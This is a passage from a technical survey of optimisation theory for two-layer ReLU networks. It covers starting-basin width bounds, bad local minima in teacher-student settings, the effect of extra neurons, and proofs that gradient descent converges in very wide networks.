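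The factor in brackets bounds the probability that the network gives a nonzero prediction on the first training example. Each neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive on that example with probability 1/2, so in a two-layer network all m are inactive with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If at least one is active, the random output weights almost surely make the prediction nonzero.

The factor ½ comes from symmetry. Flipping the signs of all the output weights negates every prediction, and the two versions of the network are equally likely. The loss is strictly convex along the line between the two sets of predictions, and zero is the midpoint of that line. The average of the two losses is therefore higher than the loss at zero, so at least one of the two versions is worse than predicting zero.

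In the introduction to an early version of the paper, Safran and Shamir wrote that a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum exists "with high probability", and they kept the words "high probability" in the published abstract. The probability they prove never exceeds one half, and it applies only to the condition on the starting point.

Without an assumption about the size of the initial weights, one half is also the best possible bound for this condition. When the initial predictions are tiny, the squared loss is above the zero-prediction loss if the predictions point, on balance, away from the labels, and below it if they point towards them. By symmetry, the two cases are equally likely. Very large initial weights almost always satisfy the condition, because predictions far from zero are usually far from the labels too. The guarantee oddly favours bad starts, but the condition is sufficient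 but not necessary, so a start that has a lower loss than the zero prediction may also have a decreasing path. However, later papers describe data on which some starts have no such path.

Later results replace the condition on the start with a condition on width. Li and colleagues show that with at least as many neurons as examples, an arbitrarily small change to any starting point gives a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, prove that at such widths every start has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. They also prove a result for random starts where the required width does not depend on the number of examples. It assumes squared loss, first-layer weights and biases drawn uniformly from a sphere, and a sufficiently regular function behind the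 labels. With probability approaching 1 as the network widens, there is a path from the start along which the loss never increases and ends near the lowest value any predictor could achieve, though not necessarily at a global minimum. The remaining gap shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m.

The path from a random start changes only the output weights, and optimising those alone is a convex problem. Venturi and colleagues point out that training only this layer generally works less well in practice than ordinary gradient descent on both layers. The path shows that a wide random network has a downhill route, but it doesn't describe what training does.

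### The path that descent takes

Safran and Shamir deliberately kept their results independent of the training method. They warned that descent can drift into another basin. It can also jump across a basin boundary in a single finite step, and stochastic gradient descent adds noise to every step.

One ICML reviewer of Safran and Shamir thought that readers might not see why a decreasing path to the global minimum doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. The reviewer suggested a plot in which this path slopes down less steeply than a path to a bad local minimum. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope at its current position, so it could follow the path to the bad minimum instead.

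The earlier example of descent failing from a good cell shows the same thing. The neuron starts at (0.1, 0.2), and the exact solution is (4, 5). The straight line to that solution stays in the starting cell, and the loss decreases all along it. At the start, the loss falls by about 2.6 per unit of distance along this line, and by about 3.1 in the steepest direction, which is close to (3, 0.9). Gradient flow starts in the steepest direction, which leads to the bad local minimum.

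## 2016: how the chance of starting in a good basin grows with width

The lemma on extra neurons implies that a wide network starts in a good cell whenever some small group of its neurons starts with suitable signs. Adding neurons makes such a group more likely, at a rate that depends on the data. Safran and Shamir prove a lower bound on the probability for each of four kinds of training set. The width needed grows only logarithmically with the number of examples or dimensions for three of them, but exponentially with the dimension for the fourth, which is data that a small network fits exactly.

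### Linearly independent examples

Suppose that the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. The labels can be anything, and the loss can be any convex function of the prediction. Then the starting basin of a network of width m contains a global minimum with probability at least

1 − n(3/4)ᵐ.

For the proof, say that a neuron covers an example if it is active on it and its output weight has the same sign as the label. (For losses other than squared loss, the relevant sign is that of the prediction with the lowest loss.) A random neuron covers a given example with probability 1/4. If every example has at least one neuron that covers it, assign each example to the first such neuron. Then set every output weight to 1 or −1, keeping its sign, and choose each neuron's weight vector w to satisfy n equations:

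- w·xₜ = |yₜ| for each example assigned to the neuron
- w·xₜ = 0 for every other example

Because the inputs are linearly independent, these equations have a solution. With that solution, exactly one neuron responds to each example with a nonzero label, and its response has the right size and sign, so the network fits all the labels.

The new weights are still in the closed starting cell. Each neuron was already active on the examples assigned to it, and its new weights have nonnegative dot products with those examples. The dot products with all other examples are zero, which is the boundary between active and inactive and so fits either state.

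For example, let the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have labels 2 and −3, and let two neurons start active on both inputs, the first with a positive output weight and the second with a negative one. The first neuron fits the first example by moving to w = (2, −2), where its dot products with the inputs are 2 and 0. The second fits the second example by moving to w = (0, 3), where its dot products are 0 and 3. With output weights 1 and −1, the predictions are 2 and −3. A third input, (2, 1), would break this argument. Because it is the sum of the other two, the first neuron would output 2 on it and could not output 0.

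The neurons are independent, so the probability that none of the m neurons covers a given example is (3/4)ᵐ. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the n examples is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, n(3/4)ᵐ.

The published proof has a small error in the rule that assigns examples to neurons. Under the rule, an example goes to a later neuron only if every earlier neuron is inactive on it and has the wrong output sign. The "and" should be "or", and the proof works with that change.

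With 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring the chance of failure below 1%. Each additional neuron reduces the bound on that chance by a quarter, so ten times as many examples need only about eight more neurons. The older argument about a random first layer required at least 1,000 neurons for 1,000 examples, and its solution could lie outside the starting cell.

### How much of this width is necessary

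For squared loss, nonzero labels and at least two neurons, the starting cell contains a global minimum only if the neurons cover every example. If they miss one, the prediction for that example is zero or has the wrong sign everywhere in the cell. The bound is therefore loose only because it uses a union bound, which counts a start twice if it misses two examples.

This loss is small once the network is moderately wide. In the earlier data, where (1, 0) has label 1 and (0, 1) has label −1, the exact probability is

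1 − 2(3/4)ᵐ + (1/2)ᵐ.

For two neurons this gives 1/8, which matches the count of 8 good cells out of 64, while the lower bound is negative and so useless. For ten neurons the exact value is 0.888 and the bound is 0.887. With 1,000 perpendicular inputs, half labelled positive and half negative, the exact probability first exceeds 99% at 40 neurons, and the bound guarantees this at 41.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) uses the same covering event to study gradient flow, and points out that logarithmic growth is also unavoidable for perpendicular inputs. Each example has probability 2⁻ᵐ of activating none of the m neurons, independently of the other examples, so the chance that every example activates at least one neuron is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ. With ten neurons and 1,000 examples, that is only about 38%.

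Two neurons are enough to fit the data when the inputs are linearly independent, because some linear function then fits all the labels and two neurons can represent any linear function. The other 39 neurons are needed only to make suitable starting signs likely.

This also shows how special the case is, since ordinary linear regression would fit the data perfectly. Safran and Shamir acknowledge that training in this regime is prone to overfitting. One ICML reviewer liked that their proofs do not simply encode each training example in the output layer. In this proof, however, the first layer does much the same thing, reproducing every label separately even if the labels are random.

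### Examples with one nonzero coordinate

The one-neuron construction with exponentially many minima used inputs that are nonzero in a single coordinate. For any training set of this form, Safran and Shamir prove that the starting basin contains a global minimum with probability at least

1 − 2d(3/4)ᵐ.

The number of examples does not appear, because the data split into at most 2d groups, one for each coordinate and sign. Within a group, the network can choose only a single slope. On inputs with a positive first coordinate, for instance, the prediction is that coordinate multiplied by

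p = v₁ max(0, w₁₁) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘ₁),

where wᵢ₁ is the first weight of neuron i. If (2, 0) has label 2 and (4, 0) has label 5, the predictions are 2p and 4p, and the best slope for squared loss is p = 1.2. No network of any width can do better on these two examples, as long as it has no biases.

To reach the best slope for a group, the network needs one neuron with the right output sign and the right sign in the relevant coordinate. A random neuron has both with probability 1/4. The same neuron can be used for several groups, because it has a separate weight for each coordinate, and that weight can be zero wherever another neuron provides the slope. A union bound over the 2d groups then gives the result.

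For d = 1,000, a network with 43 neurons starts in a basin that contains a global minimum at least 99% of the time. On the hard data set, a single neuron almost never starts in a good basin. The wider network also has a lower global minimum on that data, because two neurons with opposite weights can fit both examples on every coordinate and bring the loss to zero.

Safran and Shamir present this result as evidence that such hard constructions are brittle, and note that such data are uncommon in practice. The theorem also does not extend directly to networks with biases. Adding a bias is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to each input, which gives the input a second nonzero coordinate. A neuron can then be active on (4, 0) but not on (2, 0).

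### Labels that a small network fits

Neither of these results uses any pattern in the labels. Safran and Shamir's next theorem assumes that some network with only k neurons fits the training set exactly. It places no limit on the number of examples, but the width it requires depends heavily on the rank r of the data, the dimension of the space the inputs span.

The theorem uses squared loss and inputs of norm at most 1. It also assumes that |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ ≤ B for every neuron of the small network. For a target loss ε, define

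s = √ε/(kB) and p_ε = [s√(1 − s²/4)]^(r−1) / (2π(r − 1)).

If the width is c⌈k/p_ε⌉, where c is at least 2 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, the basin value is at most ε with probability at least

1 − e^(−ck/4).

The proof relies on random neurons that nearly copy the neurons of the small network, called targets. After rescaling, every output weight in the small network is 1 or −1 and every weight vector has norm at most B. Suppose a random neuron has the same output sign as a target and their directions, as points on the unit sphere, are at most s apart. Changing the random neuron's length to match the target's norm keeps it in the same cell. The two weight vectors then differ by at most sB = √ε/k, so their outputs differ by at most √ε/k on any input of norm 1 or less. With a near copy of each of the k targets, the total error in any prediction is at most √ε, and the loss is at most ε.

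The quantity p_ε is a lower bound on the chance that a random neuron is a near copy of a given target. It already includes the factor 1/2 for the output sign. The favourable directions form a small cap on a sphere, and the share of the sphere that the cap covers shrinks roughly like s^(r−1). Only the rank matters, not the full dimension d, because the part of a weight vector perpendicular to all the inputs does not affect any prediction.

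For k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, a near copy must point within about 3 degrees of its target. With c = 4, the theorem requires about 1,000 neurons at r = 2, 40,000 at r = 3, 32 million at r = 5 and 2 × 10¹⁴ at r = 10. Each additional dimension multiplies the required width by more than 20.

### Two gaps in the proof, and a shorter argument

The published proof counts how many random neurons are near copies and uses Chernoff's bound to show that there are probably at least k of them. The first of two gaps in this argument is that all k might be copies of the same target. We can fix this by going through the neurons in order, looking for a copy of the first target, then searching the remaining neurons for a copy of the second, and so on. The chance of success at each step is still at least p_ε.

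The other gap is in the last line of the calculation. Chernoff's bound gives a failure probability of at most e^(−(c−1)²k/(2c)), which the proof replaces with e^(−ck/4). This step is valid only if c ≥ 2 + √2 (about 3.41), but the theorem allows any c ≥ 2.

A union bound closes both gaps and gives a much better result. All m neurons miss a given target with probability at most (1 − p_ε)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one of the k targets is at most k(1 − p_ε)ᵐ. A single neuron can match two targets that have nearly the same direction and the same output sign, because its norm can be the sum of theirs. At the width in the theorem, the failure probability is at most ke^(−ck), which is below e^(−ck/4) for every c ≥ 2, so the theorem is correct as stated.

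For k = 2 and c = 4, the stated bound guarantees success with a probability of only about 86%, while the union bound guarantees more than 99.9%. At r = 3, about 27,000 neurons are enough for a 99% chance of success. The union bound improves the constants but not the exponential dependence on r, which comes from p_ε.

### Tight clusters

Safran and Shamir's last theorem allows far more examples than dimensions without requiring a low rank. It assumes that the inputs form q clusters, with q ≤ d, and that the cluster centres are linearly independent. Every input is within a distance δ of its centre, and two labels in the same cluster differ by at most γ times the distance between their inputs. With squared loss, the basin value is then at most a constant times δ² with probability at least

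1 − d(7/8)ᵐ.

If each cluster were a single point, this would be the linearly independent case with q examples. When the points in a cluster are spread out, a neuron can be active on some of them and inactive on others. The proof ignores such neurons, which the lemma on extra neurons permits.

To keep such neurons rare, the theorem requires the radius of each cluster, divided by the norm of its centre, to be at most

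2 sin(√(2π)/(16d√d)).

A random neuron then cuts a given cluster with probability at most 1/(4d), and cuts any of them with probability at most 1/4. It is active on a given centre with probability 1/2, so it is active there and cuts no cluster with probability at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Its output sign is right half the time, so it meets all three conditions with probability at least 1/8. For d = 100, 69 neurons are therefore enough for a 99% chance of starting in a good basin.

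Symmetry gives a slightly better figure. The weight vectors w and −w cut the same clusters, so among neurons that cut no cluster, half are active on any given centre. The chance of a useful neuron is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16, and 45 neurons are enough.

The useful neurons can fit the centres exactly, as in the linearly independent case. But that solution sets many dot products to zero, so the boundaries of some neurons pass through the centres of clusters they did not cut at the start. Moving each neuron back into the starting cell takes a shift proportional to δ, which causes a prediction error proportional to δ. Treating each input and label as if they belonged to the centre also causes errors proportional to δ, so the squared loss is proportional to δ². Safran and Shamir calculate the shift as if each boundary cut only one cluster. Avoiding several clusters at once can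 take a larger shift, but for small δ this changes only the constant of proportionality.

### How tight the clusters must be

The largest cluster radius that the theorem allows is about 1% of the norm of the centre in ten dimensions, 0.03% in 100 and 0.001% in 1,000. The condition is this strict partly because a random weight vector in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given centre, so its boundary passes close to every cluster. There may also be as many as d clusters to avoid.

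Looser clusters need a much wider network under this argument. If 100 clusters have perpendicular centres in 100 dimensions and a radius of 1% of the centres' norm, a random neuron has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of cutting none of them. The same proof would need roughly 150,000 neurons, instead of a few dozen, for a 99% chance of starting in a good basin.

The constant in front of δ² can also be large. The published bound on the basin value is

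δ² × [(1 + B/ρ) m (σ_max/σ_min²) ‖ŷ‖ + 2γ]².

Here B is a bound on the norms of the inputs, ρ is a lower bound on the norms of the centres, and ŷ lists one label from each cluster. The numbers σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix of centres, which are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix stretches a vector. If the centres are close to linearly dependent, σ_min is small and the bound becomes very weak.

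The factor m inside the brackets makes the guarantee worse as the network widens. For example, suppose the data form 100 clusters in 100 dimensions, with perpendicular centres of norm 1 and the largest radius allowed. Each cluster has a single label, either 1 or −1. The bound on the basin value is then about 0.19 for 69 neurons but about 39 for 1,000 neurons, even though predicting zero everywhere gives a loss of only 1.

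This growth is an artefact of the proof, because extra neurons never raise the basin value. If we keep one useful neuron to cover each centre and set the rest to zero, at most q neurons remain, so q can replace m in the bound at any width.

### What determines the width

If we replace the Chernoff argument with the union bound, all four results have the same form. Each has K requirements, and a random neuron meets any given one with probability at least p. The chance that some requirement goes unmet is at most K(1 − p)ᵐ, so a width m of about ln(K/η)/p keeps the chance of failure below η.

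| Data | Requirements (K) | Chance per neuron (p) | Example | Width for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly independent inputs | n | 1/4 | n = 1,000 | 41 |
| One nonzero coordinate per input | 2d | 1/4 | d = 1,000 | 43 |
| Rank r, fitted by k neurons | k | p_ε | k = 2, r = 3, B = 1, ε = 0.01 | about 27,000 |
| q tight clusters, q ≤ d | q | 1/8 | q = d = 100 | 69 |

The number of requirements has little effect on the required width because it appears only inside a logarithm. Each neuron's chance of meeting a requirement matters far more, and depends on whether the neuron can fit one part of the data without changing the output on the rest. If the inputs are linearly independent, a neuron can take any value on one example and be zero on the others. Inputs with one nonzero coordinate allow nearly the same freedom, as do tightly clustered inputs. In all three cases, a neuron needs only a few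 correct signs, and training within the cell can do the rest.

When there are many more examples than dimensions and no such structure, changing a neuron's response to one example usually changes its response to others. Safran and Shamir's theorem for low-rank data avoids this problem because it relies on neurons that already respond almost correctly to every possible input. It therefore holds for any number of examples, but this is also why it needs so many neurons.

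### Ordinary data

Many data sets have far more examples than dimensions, a high rank and no extremely tight clusters. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, for instance, the inputs cannot be linearly independent. Even if their rank were only 100, the low-rank theorem would require more than 10¹³² neurons for k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01. One ICML reviewer called the results incomplete, partly because they assume inputs with one nonzero coordinate or data "clustered in a particular way".

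No logarithmic bound on the width can hold for arbitrary labels in this setting, because fitting them exactly takes at least n/d neurons, or 77 in this example. A logarithmic width could be enough only if the labels had some structure that let a network in a random cell fit them with fewer neurons.

The low-rank theorem uses structure in the labels, but the width it gives is sufficient and probably far larger than necessary. The theorem requires a neuron to point in almost exactly the same direction as its target, whereas the cell depends only on which training examples activate the neuron. In Matena and Raffel's experiment with eight-dimensional inputs and labels from eight neurons, a randomly chosen cell fitted well at about 32 neurons. For k = 8 and r = 8, with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem's width is more than 10¹⁵.

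Karhadkar and colleagues later proved that, for one-dimensional inputs and networks with biases, at least 99% of the non-empty cells contain a global minimum if there are about 24,400 neurons of each output sign for 1,000 examples. This percentage is a share of the number of cells, not the probability of starting in one that contains a global minimum. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) shows that, for Gaussian inputs with n a fixed multiple of d, a random sample of sign patterns can come within a factor of order √(log n) of the best loss with weight decay.

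Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, study a stricter event, in which the starting point itself, and not just some point in its cell, is within ε of a global minimum. They assume that a smaller network can represent the target function exactly, and derive their bound for one input and one output. According to this bound, going from width m to m + 1 multiplies the probability by at least about

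0.3 × S(m + 1)²(ε/C)^(1/4),

where S is the sum of the absolute output weights in the network that represents the target, and C limits how fast the loss rises along a nearly flat direction. They conclude that global minima become easier to reach as a sufficiently wide network grows. But if ε, S and C stay fixed, this factor increases without limit, and repeated multiplication would eventually push the probability above 1. The bound can therefore hold only over a limited range of widths, or with a C that grows with the width.

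## 2017–2026: bad local minima in small networks and the effect of a few extra neurons

The width bounds from 2015–2016 describe only the cell where training starts. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied where gradient descent goes from there, using networks of up to 20 neurons. They found that descent from a random start often ends at a bad local minimum when the network has exactly as many neurons as its task requires, and much less often when it has one or two more.

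### The teacher–student test

Their test uses the teacher–student setting, with k teacher neurons, m student neurons and all output weights fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors u₁, …, uₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss is

L(W) = ½ × the average over all inputs of (student's output − teacher's output)².

This is a population loss, with no finite training set behind it, so "extra" neurons are those beyond the teacher's k. The loss has an exact formula, because the average product of two neurons' outputs depends only on their lengths and the angle θ between them (in radians):

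‖w‖‖u‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π).

A good starting cell does not explain why training succeeds in this setting. If two neurons point in different directions, some inputs activate one but not the other, so a sign pattern over all inputs fixes the direction of every neuron and leaves only the lengths free. For example, if a single student neuron starts perpendicular to a single teacher neuron, the lowest loss in its cell is 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 from predicting zero. Gradient descent can still turn the student towards the teacher and fit it exactly.

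### Bad minima at equal widths

For each pair of widths up to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random Gaussian weights. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum.

| Teacher width k | m = k | m = k + 1 | m = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
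| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

With fewer than six neurons, descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. With two extra neurons, none of 1,000 runs ended in a bad minimum, although that many runs cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Two extra neurons is far less than the fourfold width that Matena and Raffel needed before a randomly chosen cell contained a good fit.

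A run that stops moving has not necessarily reached a minimum, so they added a computer-assisted proof. A program used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient at the final point, the smallest curvature in any direction at that point, and how quickly the curvature can change nearby. If the curvature is large enough compared with the other two, the loss is higher on a small sphere around the point than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside. That minimum is not global, because the loss cannot fall to zero over such a short distance. For six neurons, the smallest curvature is at least 0.0047, and the minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the final point.

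This method proves that bad minima exist when the student and teacher networks have the same width, for every width from 6 to 20, and in several cases where the student has one extra neuron. Bad minima also exist for almost all random teachers of these widths when the input dimension is high enough. This is because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a minimum surrounded by higher loss persists when the loss changes slightly.

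The minima are "bad" only in the technical sense that they are not global. At six neurons the loss is 0.025, so the student still accounts for about 98% of the variance in the teacher's outputs. At 20 neurons it accounts for about 99% on average.

### Neurons that point the wrong way

In the bad minimum for six neurons, five student neurons roughly match five of the teacher's. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 in that neuron's direction instead of the correct value of 1. The other five students each have a component of about 0.31 in the same direction instead of 0.

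The identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 helps explain why this arrangement is stable. Reversing a neuron's weight vector leaves |z| unchanged, so only the linear term, z/2, is wrong. The network's total linear part depends only on the sum of all the weight vectors, and the other five neurons correct most of the error in it, because −0.60 + 5 × 0.31 is about 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. After that correction, turning the reversed neuron slightly no longer lowers the loss.

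Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sort the bad minima into families by the number of such "anti-aligned" neurons. Whatever the input dimension, the loss depends only on the dot products among the student neurons and between student and teacher neurons. With 17 neurons in each network, there are 442 of these dot products. The paper then assumes that all anti-aligned neurons behave alike and that all the others behave like one another, which reduces the conditions for a stationary point to 11 equations. Each solution predicts a loss, and the final losses in the simulations cluster around the predicted values.

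They followed gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for a teacher of 17 neurons and three student widths:

| Anti-aligned neurons at the end | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The first two columns do not add up to 100%, and families with five and six anti-aligned neurons also exist at width 18.

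Extra neurons clearly help, but the size of the improvement is less certain. With one extra neuron, about 41% of these runs missed the global minimum, roughly twice the share that Safran and Shamir found for the same widths. Another table in the same paper by Huang and colleagues compares training methods, and it gives ordinary gradient descent a success rate of only 77.50% with two extra neurons. When the output weights are also trained, the success rates for the three widths are 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%, so the fixed output layer does not cause the failures at equal width.

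### Splitting a neuron opens a way down

Safran and colleagues (2020) explain how a single added neuron can remove a bad minimum. They replace a neuron with weight vector w by two neurons with weight vectors αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. The student's outputs stay the same and the gradient is still zero, but the two neurons can now move apart, one by a small vector z and the other by −z.

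On most inputs both copies are active or both are inactive, and the two changes cancel. Close to the boundary w·x = 0, one copy can be active while the other is not, and the combined output then rises slightly, because max(0, a) + max(0, b) is never less than max(0, a + b). Moving the copies apart therefore lowers the loss if the student's predictions near the boundary are, on balance, too low.

This is the case for the anti-aligned neuron in the six-neuron example. On inputs perpendicular to its weight vector, the teacher's average output is 2.17 and the student's is 2.07. If the inputs have a seventh dimension that doesn't affect the teacher's output, splitting the neuron and moving the copies apart along that dimension lowers the loss. The bad minimum therefore becomes a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss decreases in some directions.

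Safran and colleagues prove that every bad minimum with m ≤ k has a neuron that can be split in this way, for every α, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98. The researchers could not prove that this condition always holds, so they tested it with student and teacher networks of equal width, using 500 runs at every width from 6 to 100, plus 100 runs at each width starting from very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons would have turned it into a saddle.

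The effect of splitting is less reliable for other networks. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) studies smooth activation functions and finite training sets. In this setting, splitting a neuron at a nondegenerate local minimum gives either only saddles or a mixture of saddles and local minima, depending on a measure of curvature for that neuron. Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles.

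### Minima that survive an extra neuron

The splitting argument covers only points that come from a minimum of the narrower network, and a wider network can have other bad minima. Safran and Shamir verified one such minimum for a teacher with eight neurons and a student with nine. Seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons, while the other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, with components of −0.49 and −0.19 in its direction. These two are not parallel, so they did not come from splitting one neuron.

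Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used the symmetry of the problem to follow families of minima as the teacher grows. At equal width, the family that includes the six-neuron example consists of bad minima from k = 6 upwards. With one extra neuron, its members are still bad minima from k = 8 upwards, and with two the family disappears. These thresholds match the smallest cases in the experiments. A more symmetric family, in which all the neurons play the same role, disappears with one extra neuron.

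The results of Huang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. At width 18, none of their runs ended with exactly one anti-aligned neuron, and they found no stable solution of that kind. Yet the family that Arjevani and Field describe should still exist for k = 17. Gradient descent may reach this family very rarely, since it did so only once in 1,000 runs at k = 8. The two papers may also classify a minimum with two reversed neurons differently. In both papers, one extra neuron removes some families and leaves others.

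### The global minima do not sit in bowls

Safran and colleagues prove that adding neurons makes the region around a global minimum less like a bowl. When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the global minima are isolated points where each student neuron equals a different teacher neuron. The loss around each one is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. Descent still fails most often at these widths.

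With one extra neuron, two student neurons can split a teacher neuron u into αu and (1 − α)u. Every α between 0 and 1 gives zero loss, so the minima form continuous sets. The loss is not locally convex around any global minimum where no neuron is zero, because arbitrarily close to it there are points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The function x²y² behaves similarly. It is zero along both axes and positive elsewhere, but at (0.1, 0.1) it curves downwards along the line x + y = 0.2, which meets both axes.

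The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails. It requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, which would make the loss fall exponentially. Suppose two students share u equally and then move apart, one by a distance t perpendicular to u and the other by t in the opposite direction. Their errors cancel except on a thin band of inputs, and both the band's width and the error within it are proportional to t. The loss is therefore about 0.42t³, while the squared gradient is proportional to t⁴, so the ratio of squared gradient to loss goes to zero as t shrinks. With one teacher and two students, the loss under gradient flow along this direction falls only as 1/time³.

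Such directions are rare, because the displacements of the students that share a teacher neuron must cancel exactly. In most other directions, the loss curves upwards along the line from the minimum. Safran and colleagues show that gradient descent with a little added noise converges from nearby points if a slightly stronger version of this property holds. They checked the stronger version numerically but did not prove it.

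Extra neurons therefore help by creating descent paths out of bad minima, even though they make the loss near good minima less regular. This is consistent with the 2015 definition of a basin, which does not require the loss to be convex.

### Two neurons

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a student and a teacher with two neurons each, where the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and make an angle of at most 90 degrees. They show that every stationary point at which both student weight vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle. They also prove that gradient flow on the population loss converges to a global minimum from every start except a set of probability zero.

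When the initial weights are small, the two student neurons hardly affect each other at first, and both turn towards the bisector of the teacher's two weight vectors. They grow along that line until they are close to a saddle point at which the two students are identical. If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular, each student has a length of about 0.76 at the saddle, and the loss is 0.089, compared with 0.66 for predicting zero. Moving the students apart lowers the loss, so the small difference between them grows exponentially until each one matches a different teacher neuron.

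How long training stays near the saddle depends on how much the students differed at initialisation. In the proof, this time grows only logarithmically with the input dimension if the initial random weights are suitably small and meet conditions that hold with constant probability. In the experiments, the time from the split to the global minimum barely depended on the dimension.

This result fits the earlier experiments, which found no bad minima below six neurons, but the proof does not cover teacher networks with three, four or five neurons. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs and uses the population loss. On some finite training sets, training from an initialisation near zero fails to reach a global minimum at every width.

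### Finite training sets

*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that ReLU networks have bad local minima on almost all finite data sets, whereas earlier counterexamples used specially constructed data. The proof does not show how often gradient descent reaches these minima.

Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Golestani (2020), in *Bounds on Over-Parameterization for Guaranteed Existence of Descent Paths*, prove that when the number of examples n is at least m + 2d − 2, some training sets produce a stricter kind of bad minimum, around which the squared loss rises in every direction except along rescalings of a neuron that leave the loss unchanged. No descending path leads from such a point to a global minimum.

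For a network with 100 neurons and ten input dimensions, the earlier results for m ≥ n guarantee a descending path from every start with up to 100 examples. With 118 or more examples, some training sets have starts with no such path. Neither result covers 101 to 117 examples. The network has 1,000 first-layer weights, so having several times as many weights as examples does not guarantee a descending path.

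The 2015 theorem about strictly decreasing paths has no condition on width, but it does not conflict with the local minima that Sharifnassab and colleagues construct. It applies only when the starting loss is higher than the loss from predicting zero. No local minimum has a loss that high, because shrinking all the output weights slightly would lower it, so the theorem never applies at those points. It can apply to a random start, but descent soon brings the loss below that level, where the theorem no longer guarantees a decreasing path.

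## 2018–2022: proofs that gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks

By 2018, theorists could describe the cell where a wide network starts and many of the minima it might reach, but they could rarely prove that gradient descent from a random start fits a given training set. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier work on the shape of the loss, including Safran and Shamir's, does not imply that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. They proved that gradient descent reaches one if the loss is squared loss, no two training inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough.

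Du and colleagues built on Li and Liang's observation, earlier in 2018, that most of the sign pattern stays the same while a wide network trains. They say that Li and Liang's own convergence result is for the cross-entropy loss and requires a wider network for greater accuracy, so it does not show that any finite network reaches zero loss.

### An equation for the predictions

Du and colleagues start with Gaussian first-layer weights and output weights of 1/√m or −1/√m, each equally likely. This scaling keeps the initial predictions about the same size at every width. For their main theorem, they train only the first layer and assume that every input has length 1 and the labels are bounded by a constant. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

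Their key step is to follow the predictions and not the weights. Let eₛ be the error on example s, meaning the label minus the prediction. Under gradient flow, this error pushes the weight vector of every neuron that is active on xₛ, and the push changes the prediction on another example xₜ if the neuron is active there too. Adding up over the neurons gives

rate of change of N(xₜ) = Hₜ₁e₁ + Hₜ₂e₂ + … + Hₜₙeₙ,

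where Hₜₛ is the dot product xₜ·xₛ multiplied by the share of neurons that are active on both examples.

The matrix H depends on the weights only through the activity pattern, so it is constant inside a cell. If training never left its starting cell, its dynamics would follow a linear equation with a simple solution. In general, however, H changes whenever a sign flips.

At a random start, the share of neurons active on both of two inputs is close to its expected value, (180 − θ)/360 for inputs at an angle of θ degrees. In a wide network, H is therefore close to a fixed matrix H∞ with entries

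cos θ × (180 − θ)/360.

For two inputs at 60 degrees, the diagonal entries of H∞ are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are 1/6. If both predictions are too low by 1, each rises at a rate of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If one is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, each moves towards its label at a rate of only 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. These two rates are the eigenvalues of H∞, and the smaller one, λ0, limits how fast training can fit the hardest combination of labels. At 10 degrees, λ0 is only 0.035, because the two inputs activate nearly the same neurons and a weight update that raises one prediction raises the other almost as much.

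Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. This is because each example then has its own boundary in the space of a neuron's weights, the same reason as for the rank of a random first layer's outputs.

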